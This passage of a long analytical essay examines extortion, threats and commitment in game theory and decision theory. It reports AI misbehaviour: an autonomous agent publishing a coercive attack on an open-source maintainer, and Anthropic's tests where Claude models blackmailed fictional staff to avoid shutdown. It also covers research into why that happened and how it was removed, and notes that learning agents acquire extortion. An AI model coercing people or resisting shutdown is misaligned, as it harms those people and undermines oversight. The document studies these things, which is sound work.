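With the payoffs used here, one strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 27/32 after both players cooperated, 9/32 after only it cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent did, and never after both defected. If the opponent always cooperates, it averages 8.1 and the extortioner averages 11.2. If the opponent always defects, both average 5. The opponent therefore does better by giving in, and the extortioner then gets more than the 10 it would get from mutual cooperation.

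Press and Dyson distinguished between opponents that merely evolve towards higher scores and opponents with a "theory of mind", which understand that the extortioner also has a strategy. An evolving opponent gives in, but one with a theory of mind might hold out in the hope that the extortioner will change its strategy. The target in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma faces a similar choice, and in both cases holding out is useful only if the extortioner, or whoever chose its strategy, is responsive.

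Evolution may not produce such extortioners, because they do badly against each other. Each insists on gaining twice as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 5. In a population of these extortioners and agents that always cooperate, the extortioners do better only until they reach 28% of the population. Programs with the Nuke rule do even worse against each other, since two of them will blow each other up. If everyone else gives in, these programs lose their advantage at 4.7% of the population.

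More general studies also found that evolution tends not to favour extortion. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones, unless they can recognise each other. According to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (2013), extortion succeeds only in very small populations. Strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection can displace it, and evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies.

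*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never have to face one another. The paper's example is a host species that enslaves the organisms living inside it. Within a single population, selection tends to remove extortion policies, so a target that encounters one is more likely to be facing a recent mutation or a by-product. If the threatener comes from a separate population, its policy may well have spread because targets gave in.

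Selection can also produce extortioners that extort only some opponents. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 204 strategies, with matches of 2,000 turns, each repeated 60 times. Three pure extortioners won at least 85% of their matches but came 200th, 201st and 202nd by total score, because they spent about two thirds of their turns in mutual defection. One of them averaged 1.82 points a turn, while tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, averaged 2.64 without winning a match.

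The top strategies, which an automated search had trained to maximise their scores, averaged about 2.94. They extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. Nobody had designed them to do this, but they behave much like the Prudent Extorter from the LessWrong thread. A trained threatener can therefore respond to an individual target it has never met. But it can learn what the target is like by playing a few rounds, and no threatener can try out the Nuke button in this way. To tell targets apart in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, it would have to read their code.

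People resist extortion more than a simple learner would. In a 2014 experiment, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play the repeated game against computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent, but generous programs earned more overall, because people refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner even though refusing lowered their own earnings too. The programs were fixed, so refusing could not make them less extortionate during the game. But anyone choosing a program to play against people would have good reason to pick a generous one, and that choice would be a response to how people in general treat extortioners.

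### Extortion that agents learn in training

Agents have learned extortion without anyone programming it in. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called M-FOS to earn as much as possible over a long series of games while its opponent was also learning. One opponent was a naive learner, which adjusts its policy to raise its own score and treats the other player as fixed. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −2. M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14, which is less than the learner would have got by always defecting.

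M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between plain defection and a policy resembling extortion, exploiting the learner's small updates. Against a different opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and work out the best reply, M-FOS learned something close to zero-determinant extortion. Lu and colleagues believed that no learning algorithm had done this before.

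They also ran a game of Chicken that comes closer to the Nuke rule, since each driver lost 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerved, that driver lost 1 and the other gained 1. LOLA, an older algorithm that accounts for how its opponent is about to learn, usually went straight after a single update. As a result, it scored 0.94 against a naive learner but averaged −85.96 against another LOLA agent.

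LOLA even beat M-FOS, by 0.87 to −0.94, when M-FOS had to start from a random policy. But when M-FOS could choose its starting policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5. LOLA's first update depended on its opponent's current policy, so an opponent could deter it by starting with the right one. Lu and colleagues suspected that once LOLA was heading straight, it would keep going whether or not the other driver swerved. A threatener can therefore respond to its opponent briefly and then stop responding.

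An agent that influences how others learn does not always harm them. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained an agent called Shaper against naive learners in more complicated games. In a coin-collecting game, Shaper scored 4.63 and the learner −3.35. But in a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper scored 22.4 and the learner 21.5, while agents in pairs without a shaping agent scored only 5 to 7 each.

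In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained "learning-aware" agents, which can observe how their opponents learn, against naive learners. The agents became extortioners. When two of them then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Training against naive learners first mattered, because groups containing only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. In groups that escaped it, the chance to exploit naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to stop always defecting.

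This can happen without special training methods. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponent was another learning agent in half the games and a simple strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the other half. The agents weren't told which kind they were facing, so they had to work it out from the moves so far and adapt during the game, which is known as in-context learning. They learned to cooperate with each other. When they were told who the opponent was, or never played against the simple strategies, they ended up in mutual defection.

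To find out why, Weis and colleagues repeated the process in stages, using ten random seeds:

1. They trained an agent against simple strategies only. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its habit of adapting.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more, both within a game and over the course of training, until they were largely cooperative.

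The extortion in the second stage was not accidental in the sense that matters here. Training produced it because the frozen agent gave in, and would not have favored it if that agent had always defected. But a target that meets the finished extortioner for the first time had no influence on its training. The extortioner therefore belongs in the unresponsive share, unless it can still adapt to the target or the target shares its policy with the agents used in training.

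Mutual extortion turns into cooperation in these versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may not when the threat is nuclear. In these games, a punishment takes away a few points and either player can go back to cooperating in the next round, so the agents can influence each other gradually, but there is no next round after an agent presses Nuke. LOLA's results against itself in Chicken are probably a better guide to what happens when two learners both insist on a disastrous threat.

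### Evolved commitment

Evolution can also favour a willingness to carry out threats that harm the one who carries them out. The economist Robert Frank, building on Schelling, argued in the 1980s that emotions such as anger and guilt help people commit to acts that would otherwise be irrational. Jack Hirshleifer made a similar argument. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this idea, and that it explains human behaviour better than the usual models of cooperation do.

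Akdeniz and van Veelen's first example is the Ultimatum Game, where a responder who is known to reject low offers gets better ones. A disposition to reject low offers can therefore increase a person's evolutionary fitness, even though the act of rejecting one never does. They call such behaviour "rationally irrational", the term Parfit had used for his threat-ignorer.

The same mechanism can make people trustworthy. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's trust game, one player can keep €3 or give it to a second player, which doubles it to €6. If the second player is selfish, the first keeps the €3 and the second gets nothing. If the second player is committed to returning €4, the first ends up with €4 and the second with €2. But commitment can also harm the common good, and Akdeniz and van Veelen see anger and vengefulness as products of the same process.

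Someone with an evolved desire for revenge may sincerely want to retaliate, even if it would ruin him, without calculating how his victim will respond. To his victim, this looks like an accidental threat. But if the desire evolved because it made other people give in, it has a strategic history, and it might have died out among people who never gave in. His victim can't change that history by refusing now, just as a single target can't deter a threatener that doesn't check how the target will respond. Refusers as a group might affect which dispositions spread in future, provided that the resulting conflicts harm vengeful people enough.

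Evolution could favour committed refusers for the same reason, as long as others can recognise them. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge the problem Parfit had noted, that only seeming committed would be even better. They set it aside because people do reject unfair offers and return money entrusted to them.

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated how agents that can imperfectly detect one another's type might evolve. A population of 10,000, which started with equal numbers of agents that always cooperated, agents that always defected (as CDT recommends) and agents that followed FDT, played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Before each game, both players received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and otherwise defected. Topper calculated that their average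 payoff in the first generation would be 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and in his simulation they eventually took over the population.

When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, cooperating was never worthwhile for FDT agents, so they behaved exactly like defectors. When it was right about 65% of the time or more, they eventually became dominant. They could take over when defectors initially made up about 90% of the population, but only if mutation kept creating new FDT agents.

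This is some evidence that a modest ability to read others can be enough for selection to favour agents that treat their decisions as linked. But Topper's model had no way to produce defectors that looked like FDT agents, and such defectors would have exploited the real ones. His Prisoner's Dilemma also contained no threats, so it doesn't show that refusers would survive among extortionists.

### Does it matter whether the threatener models the target?

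An FDT agent takes account of a prediction if the predictor is running something like the agent's own decision procedure, but ignores a mere correlation. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no sharp line between these cases. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It isn't modelling the agent's reasoning, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the original appeal of taking one box didn't depend on how the predictor makes its predictions.

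He also imagines a physical process that makes people inclined to take one box and independently causes money to appear in the closed box. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation. If an agent instead looks at the process and then puts the money in the box, FDT would presumably treat this as a prediction and change its advice. But the agent could be as simple as we like, so at some point a tiny difference in its sophistication would have to reverse the advice.

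Finally, MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and omits it whenever an ordinary one shows it. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the two calculators are running different algorithms. If it means the opposite, they are running the same algorithm with different notation.

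Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on a draft, replied that dependence can be a matter of degree. Perhaps 10% of Scots, including the agent, take both boxes because they read a certain fairy tale as children. If the agent had decided differently, those people might have too, and the predictor's statistics would have been slightly different, but perhaps not enough to change its prediction. In that case, taking both boxes could be correct. Demski also pointed out that the recommendations of any theory that compares expected values will reverse at some threshold. He conceded that FDT's problem with impossible suppositions is unsolved, but thought that other decision theories would eventually face it too.

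A threatener that extorts every program from one manufacturer because 99% of them gave in last year closely resembles MacAskill's predictor. It knows nothing about how this target makes decisions. If the target shares its decision procedure with 2% of the manufacturer's programs, a policy of refusing would raise the share of refusers from 1% to 3%, and extortion would still be worthwhile. If it shares the procedure with 5%, the share would rise to 6%, and extortion would no longer be worthwhile. The target can work this out without deciding whether the threatener's statistics count as a model of it.

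The reversal is also less troubling than it sounds, because the value of refusing falls smoothly as *a* falls. Where the advice changes, refusing and giving in are equally good, so a target that is slightly wrong about *a* loses very little.

MacAskill's doubt about algorithms is harder to answer for a target that has already found the rule, because the target has to identify which threateners would have acted differently if its own procedure had given a different output. The manufacturer has an easier task because, before releasing anything, it could show threateners a version that refuses and a version that gives in, and count how many install the rule for only one of them.

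## Can inspection reveal the origin?

A target that has just found the Nuke rule can't run the manufacturer's experiment, because it is too late to show the threatener two versions of itself. But it has the threatener's code and might hope to find traces there of how the rule arose.

Suppose a strategic threatener used a routine that simulates the target and installs the Nuke rule if the simulated target gives in. The routine would reveal the program's origin, but once the rule is in place, the threatener can delete the routine without changing the program's behaviour. The threatener can also delete comments and old versions, or add a fake evolutionary history. It can't delete the Nuke rule, because the program would no longer extort anyone. So the target can rely on what the code shows about the program's behaviour, at least if no part of the code is hidden, but not on signs of origin that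 don't affect behaviour, because those are easy to remove or forge.

A strategic threatener has a reason to forge evidence of an accident if targets are gentler with accidents. If a target gives in only to rules that look accidental, a strategic threatener that passes as accidental gets 15 instead of 10. A truly accidental threatener has even more to gain from proving that it is one, since it gets 15 if the target believes it and −100 if the target refuses. A program that offers no proof may still be accidental, because one that picked up the rule through some quirk of evolution may have no records to show.

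### Boulders, and agents that look like them

The commenter Wei Dai objected to Samin's advice about stones by pointing out that drivers swerve for boulders. Dai worried that agents therefore have an incentive to make themselves look like part of nature. They might even gain by actually becoming simpler and giving up LDT or any detailed modelling of other agents.

Bandits have a similar incentive. Suppose they tell some farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the bandits would happily kill the farmers and take the wheat anyway, this is an uncontrived warning in Elhauge's sense, and the farmers may do better to comply. So bandits who would never fight have reason to act eager to. In a LessWrong discussion of this case, one commenter pointed out that the farmers then have to estimate whether the bandits are bluffing, which is much more complicated than never giving in to threats.

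Another commenter didn't see why boulders were a problem, since either some agent stands to benefit from your giving in or none does. An agent that turns itself into a rock for a single encounter and collects the winnings afterwards is still an agent. Someone else gave a similar answer about the rock with "$9" painted on it that supposedly beats an LDT agent in the Ultimatum Game. The rock can't enjoy the $9, so if anyone has won, it is the person who painted the number and put the rock in front of you.

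Samin had agreed that an agent should swerve for a natural boulder, but added that it should not swerve for one that somebody made to influence drivers, even if the maker had never heard of LDT and just expected most people to swerve. He thinks LDT agents pay their rent because the landlord could let the flat to someone else, and because they are sure the landlord hasn't modified itself to make this true. He also mentioned a way to avoid choosing between swerving and crashing. If some agents can turn into animals, and you can't tell them from real ones, you can sometimes put a charging animal to sleep with a tranquilliser gun, which, unlike a crash, does little harm if the animal is real.

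### Messengers and delegates

An agent that doesn't want to make itself as unresponsive as a boulder can send an unresponsive representative instead. For example, a company may employ customer-service staff to send angry customers away empty-handed, with no power to offer a refund or refer the complaint to a manager. Arguing with these staff is futile. But the company decided how much discretion to give them, and it may have given them none because it expected customers to give up.

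The natural reply is to treat a delegate as an extension of its sender. A target that meets a program with the Nuke rule should ask whether someone sent it, and whether that sender would have acted differently if the target had had a different policy. The program may not contain the answer to either question.

The target should also consider the sender's payoffs instead of the delegate's. Suppose the sender stays at home and loses only its program in an explosion, which leaves it with −10 instead of −100. If the target gives in with probability p, the sender averages 15p − 10(1 − p). This is less than the 10 it would get without extortion only if p is below 80%. To deter the sender, the target therefore has to refuse more than one delegate in five, whereas refusing more than one in 23 is enough to deter a threatener that would be caught in the explosion itself.

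Inspecting a delegate may not even reveal how it will behave. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers a defender who has captured an attacking AI agent and can examine how it would respond to defences or provocations. The examination may be of little value if the attacker can still update the agent or its instructions. AI could also make it easier to trace an attack to its source, because it can search through large amounts of evidence. But attackers will be harder to tell apart if they use similar tools or have AI imitate someone else's style.

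### Accidents chosen on purpose

In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, an accidental threatener gets 15 when the target gives in, just as a strategic one does, so looking for whoever benefits is of limited help in telling them apart. Similarly, a garage at the bottom of a hill may earn money whenever a boulder dents a car, but that doesn't show that the owner is rolling the boulders. The target needs to know whether the benefit explains why the threatener's rule exists.

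Samin's rule about boulders similarly works only if you can recognise which boulders somebody made to influence you. The commenter who suggested looking for the beneficiary accepted that people who do so might still misjudge the situation. In the commenter's view, uncertainty is unavoidable, and smarter agents can probably deceive you whatever decision theory you use. That is a fair defence of LDT, but the target still has to decide how to respond.

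A threatener might not need to lie about the rule's history. It could train thousands of programs for some innocent purpose, search them for one that happened to pick up the Nuke rule, and send that one to meet the target. A complete and accurate record of the program's training would show that it learned the rule by accident. Only the choice of program would be strategic, and nothing inside the program would reveal that choice.

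### What an imperfect test is worth

Even so, an imperfect test of origin can be useful. The figures that follow are an original calculation using the payoffs of the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the test labels 90% of accidental rules "accidental", but also gives that label to 20% of strategic rules whose makers have tried to disguise them, and labels all other rules "strategic".

The simplest way to use the test is to give in when the label is "accidental" and refuse when it is "strategic". A strategic threatener that installs the rule then averages 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 100 = −77, so it leaves its code alone and the target gets 10. Against accidental threateners, the target averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2. With a share x of accidental threateners, its overall average is

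10(1 − x) − 8.2x = 10 − 18.2x,

which is better than always giving in when x is below about 44%.

That is a big improvement on always refusing, which stops being worthwhile at 7.27%. But up to 64%, a target with no test can do better by giving in just under 22/23 of the time than by always giving in. The target with the test does worse because it refuses four in five disguised strategic threateners, when refusing about one in 23 would be enough to deter them.

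So the target should combine the test with a random choice. It always gives in when the label is "accidental", and gives in just under 94.6% of the time when the label is "strategic". The target then gives in to a disguised strategic threatener with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.946, or about 95.7%, which is just low enough to deter the threatener. It refuses an accidental threatener only 0.54% of the time. The target averages 1.45 against accidental threateners, and the policy does better than always giving in as long as x is below about 93.5%.

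In 1,000 encounters that include 50 accidental threateners, this target suffers 0.27 explosions on average, compared with about 2.2 if it randomises without a test. The test reduces explosions by a factor of eight because it labels disguised strategic rules "strategic" eight times as often as it does accidental ones (80% against 10%).

The advantage shrinks as threateners get better at disguise:

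| Disguised strategic rules that pass as accidental | Highest safe surrender probability on the label "strategic" | Explosions per 1,000 accidental threateners | Better than always giving in if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.6% | 5.4 | 93.5% |
| 50% | 91.3% | 8.7 | 90.0% |
| 80% | 78.3% | 21.7 | 78.3% |
| 90% | 56.5% | 43.5 | 64.3% |
| 95% | 13.0% | 87.0 | 47.4% |

If 90% of disguised rules pass, the test is useless, because they are labeled "accidental" as often as genuine accidents are. Above 90%, disguised rules get that label more often than genuine accidents do, so the label is, if anything, slight evidence of disguise, and the target would do better to ignore the test.

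Once disguise succeeds more than 22/23 of the time, the scheme no longer deters strategic threateners, even if the target always refuses on the label "strategic", because too few of them get that label. For example, if 97% of disguised rules pass as accidental, a strategic threatener averages 0.97 × 15 − 0.03 × 100 = 11.55 by installing the rule, which is more than the 10 it would get without it. The target averages −1.06 against strategic threateners and −8.2 against accidental ones, both worse than if it had always given in. It would have to go back to sometimes refusing whatever the label.

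A target may find it hard to tell how well threateners can disguise strategic rules as accidental ones. As long as its policy deters strategic threateners, every rule it meets is accidental. In its records, the test's "strategic" label would therefore appear wrong every time, and the test would look like a waste of effort. Trying the test on old strategic rules won't help much either, because a future threatener can study the test before designing its disguise.

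Countries face a similar problem when they must decide whether an incident was an attack. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies coalitions that jointly own a deterrent and need a procedure for deciding when to retaliate. A procedure that makes retaliation more likely may deter attackers better, but it also raises the risk of escalation after a false alarm. The paper treats each procedure as a classifier and compares several for a coalition of four members.

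A target with two tests of origin must also choose how to combine their results. Suppose each test is as accurate as the one above and their errors are independent. If the target considers refusing only when both results are "strategic", it can deter strategic threateners with about 0.7 explosions per 1,000 accidental threateners. If one "strategic" result is enough, the figure is about 8.6, which is worse than with a single test. Requiring agreement works well here because the target can deter strategic threateners by refusing only a few of them. However, if both tests rely on the same history, forging that history could make both results wrong.

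### An AI agent with a published personality

Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, faced the question of origin in early 2026. He rejected a code change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

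In one instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh examined the public activity of the account that had attacked him. It had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously, but it didn't show whether someone had told the agent to retaliate against people who got in its way. So he asked the agent's owner to come forward with the history of SOUL.md, the file that described the agent's personality.

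The owner came forward anonymously and published the file. It contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole, and it didn't mention attacking anyone. The agent had permission to edit the file, and the owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. One line with a spelling mistake, "Your a scientific programming God!", looked human-written, while many others read like AI text.

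In a later post, copied in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that its owner had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. Even if the agent did act on its own, he couldn't tell whether its owner had set it up to be combative or it had drifted that way through its own edits. He also noted that the owner could have made up the whole file.

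People could read the file that was supposed to explain the agent's behaviour but still couldn't be sure where the behaviour came from. Shambaugh didn't think the exact origin mattered much to everyone else, because attacks like this are now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. It matters more to a maintainer choosing a policy. Refusing to give in might discourage an owner who orders attacks to get code accepted, but it wouldn't have stopped a file from gradually changing by accident. An accidental policy can also become strategic if someone keeps it because it gets results. The owner in this case left the agent running for six days after the attack.

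### Why did Claude blackmail people?

Investigators can learn more if they control how a system is made. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published tests in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional staff to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. It isn't clear that the model would lose anything by carrying out the threat, so the behaviour fits the definition of an extortion policy only loosely, but one can still ask where it came from.

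Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant, partly through rewards for good responses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two possible causes of the behaviour. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, or the model might have picked it up in pretraining and post-training failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible.

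The difference matters to a target. If training had rewarded blackmail because simulated victims gave in, the policy would exist because blackmail worked. If the model was imitating text about AIs in its training data, the policy was a by-product that no victim could have prevented by refusing.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the problem came from the safety training for the Claude 4 models. Most of it consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They think that when one of these models was acting as an agent in a company, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI to do in such a story, based partly on bad examples from science fiction.

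Several experiments support this account. In one, Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training on a smaller model and found that the rate of harmful behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If this training had been teaching the model to blackmail, the rate should have risen. The run concentrated on alignment data, though, so it is weaker evidence on whether rewards for other tasks, such as coding, might have caused the problem.

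Kutasov and colleagues also changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. You would expect this if safety training had improved the Claude character but had not changed the model's general expectations about AIs. Even under the name Claude, the rate of sabotage was quite high.

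They then tried to change those expectations directly by training a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction about AIs that behave well, before giving it ordinary chat training. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one that hadn't been trained on them. A larger collection, which added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that behaved better after training on documents of this kind kept that advantage through further training with rewards.

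A remedy can work without acting on the original cause, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. But the results of the experiments with names and stories would both be harder to explain if accidental rewards were the main cause.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the influence of pretraining text more directly, by training small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch and varying what they read about AI. The models then answered questions where they had to choose between a good action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding a shutdown. They chose the harmful action 45% of the time after ordinary pretraining, 31% when most text about AI had been filtered out, and 9% when synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs had been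 added instead.

Adding documents about badly behaved AIs had less consistent effects. It raised the rate from 45% to 51%, but made no difference on questions about topics that the documents didn't cover. After post-training, the model trained on these documents did better than the ordinary one, although other ways of adding them had lasting harmful effects. The results show that training on text about AIs can change a model's behaviour, but not that this is why Claude resorted to blackmail. The filtered model still chose the harmful action 31% of the time, so text about AI can't be the only source of such behaviour.

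### Removing the behaviour

Knowing the probable origin helped Anthropic remove the behaviour, but the obvious method didn't work very well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI thinking about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement with far less data by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

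Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of test runs. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that neither Haiku 4.5 nor any later Claude model had blackmailed anyone in these tests. Haiku 4.5's result is weaker evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Opus 4.5's rate of 0% is better evidence of a general improvement, because it had no such training.

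Anthropic removed the policy because it didn't want its models to blackmail people, and it could do so because it controlled their training. Nobody had to refuse any blackmail for that to happen. A target facing a finished model could perhaps repeat the experiment with names, if it had a copy to run, but it couldn't retrain the model on different stories to see what changed. Anthropic also had good reason to look for the true explanation, whereas a strategic threatener would want investigators to find an innocent one.

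### Can these tests tell a target how common accidents are?

Anthropic built the blackmail scenarios to see whether models would do something harmful, so the blackmail rates are poor estimates of x, the accidental share of extortionists. A member of its alignment team, whom the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, said the point of the exercise was to have "visceral" results to describe to policymakers. Lynch and colleagues, who found other kinds of misbehaviour in newer models, similarly warn that they searched for failures and often tailored their scenarios to the models they were testing. A rate of 96% means that the model nearly always does the harmful thing in that scenario, but the scenario itself may almost never occur.

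Even an accurate rate for models in ordinary use wouldn't be enough to work out x, which also depends on how many people set out to extort. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 AI agents would blackmail someone by accident. If people deliberately build another 90 in every 10,000 to do the same, x is 10%. If they build only one, x is about 91%. In both cases, always giving in would work better for the target than always refusing. Randomising without a test would work better than always giving in when x is 10%, but worse when x is 91%.

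## What if the threatener has committed to punishing refusal?

A policy of refusing deters threateners that check how a target will respond before they install the Nuke rule. CronoDAS's original question was about a threatener that nukes everyone who refuses, even rocks. It wants its other victims to see that turning into a rock won't save them, and it accepts an occasional explosion to keep them obedient.

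If the threatener committed to punishing refusal before it considered the target, the target's policy can't deter it, so it counts towards the unresponsive share worked out earlier. Unlike an accidental threatener, it made itself unresponsive deliberately, so that refusing wouldn't work. Every strategic threatener has the same reason to do this. If they all did, the unresponsive share would be close to 100%, and the target would do best to give in every time.

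### Punishing refusers to impress an audience

Suppose a threatener deals with many targets, all of which can read its code, and its payoffs add up across encounters. If its rule exempts refusers, every target has a reason to become a refuser. One explosion cancels the gains from 22 successful extortions, so blowing up a refuser is worthwhile only if it keeps more than 22 other targets giving in. For someone who sends a program and gets only −10 when it explodes, it is worthwhile if it keeps more than four other targets giving in.

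Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written several analyses of blackmail, describes an extortioner with twenty victims in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. This extortioner might actually hope that one of them resists, since making an example of that one will get full payment from the other nineteen. (In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, nineteen wouldn't be quite enough.)

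Armstrong contrasts this with brinkmanship, where someone threatens to blow up a deal that both sides want. A business partner with a reputation for doing that will get fewer offers and worse ones, because people can take their business elsewhere. An extortioner's victims can't. What a reputation for toughness is worth also depends on how many parties there are on each side:

| Extortioners | Targets | What Armstrong expects |
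|---|---|---|
| One | One | Nobody else to impress, so the outcome depends on how credible each side is to the other, as in the Cold War |
| One | Many | The extortioner gains by punishing refusers |
| Many | One | The target gains by refusing, even at great cost, like a government that won't negotiate with terrorists |
| Many | Many | Both sides want a reputation, and several outcomes can be stable |

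In the comments, Armstrong suggested testing for extortion in his sense by asking whether it would be worth threatening someone you know will refuse, and then carrying out the threat at a loss, as a warning to others. By this test, a dominant retailer could count as an extortionist. Suppose no supplier can go below $10, the retailer spends $1 on checking each one, and a supplier it has already checked offers $10.50. Going elsewhere would cost at least $11, so the retailer would lose at least $0.50 by rejecting the offer. But rejecting it publicly would show other suppliers that the retailer will pay only the minimum.

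An audience can change whether something counts as a threat. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong says that carrying out a true threat must leave the extortioner worse off. With a large enough audience, carrying out the threat leaves the extortioner better off overall. It would then be a warning under Parfit's definition, but it would still be contrived under Elhauge's, because the threatener wouldn't press Nuke if there were nobody to frighten.

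### Who adapts to whom?

Armstrong introduced the Countess and the Baron in *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), as part of a model of blackmail that he credited to Yudkowsky. The Baron can reveal their affair, which would make each of them lose 100, or keep quiet. The Countess can pay him 10 or not. The Baron has four tactics, each of which specifies what he will do if she pays and if she doesn't. For each tactic, he imagines that she already knows it and makes her best reply.

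If the Baron would keep quiet whatever she did, or reveal the affair only if she paid, she keeps her money and they both get 0. If he would reveal it regardless, they both get −100. If he would reveal it only if she didn't pay, she pays and he gets 10, so he chooses blackmail. The harm he would do himself doesn't matter to him because he expects never to carry out the threat, and Armstrong joked that he could add a promise to burn down his own palace.

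The Baron wins because the Countess takes his tactic as given, and he chooses it expecting her to respond to it. Yudkowsky called this a superior epistemic vantage. Two agents can't both have it over each other, because each would have to be right that the other takes its policy as given. When Armstrong suggested that the Countess couldn't escape, Yudkowsky objected that the model showed only how to blackmail a Countess designed in one particular way.

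Readers of the post disagreed about how anyone gets this advantage. One thought that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation, including those it has never thought about. Someone also suggested that the Countess should give in only to blackmailers who would threaten her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. That would be an ideal policy against the Nuke rule too, because the target would give in only if the rule arose by accident. But the target would need to know the rule's origin, and a strategic threatener has good reason to hide it.

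### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described what happens when both sides want the Baron's advantage. He considered agents he called consequentialists, which choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and also cowards, because they adapt to whatever threats they find. Each therefore wants to bind itself before the other does. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

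An agent moves second if it learns what the other has committed to and takes this into account, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. It might learn this by reading code or just by thinking hard about what the other would do. Agents in a commitment race therefore have a reason to bind themselves before they have thought much, which is when they are most likely to choose badly.

Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then make themselves punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them gains in proportion to the most that each could have hoped for. Suppose they can divide 20 between them, but one has no use for more than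 10. The Nash solution gives them 10 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 13.3 to the party that can use all 20 and 6.7 to the other. If the party that can use all 20 follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and asks for 13.3, it thinks its demand is fair, but the other thinks it is bullying. They go to war, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

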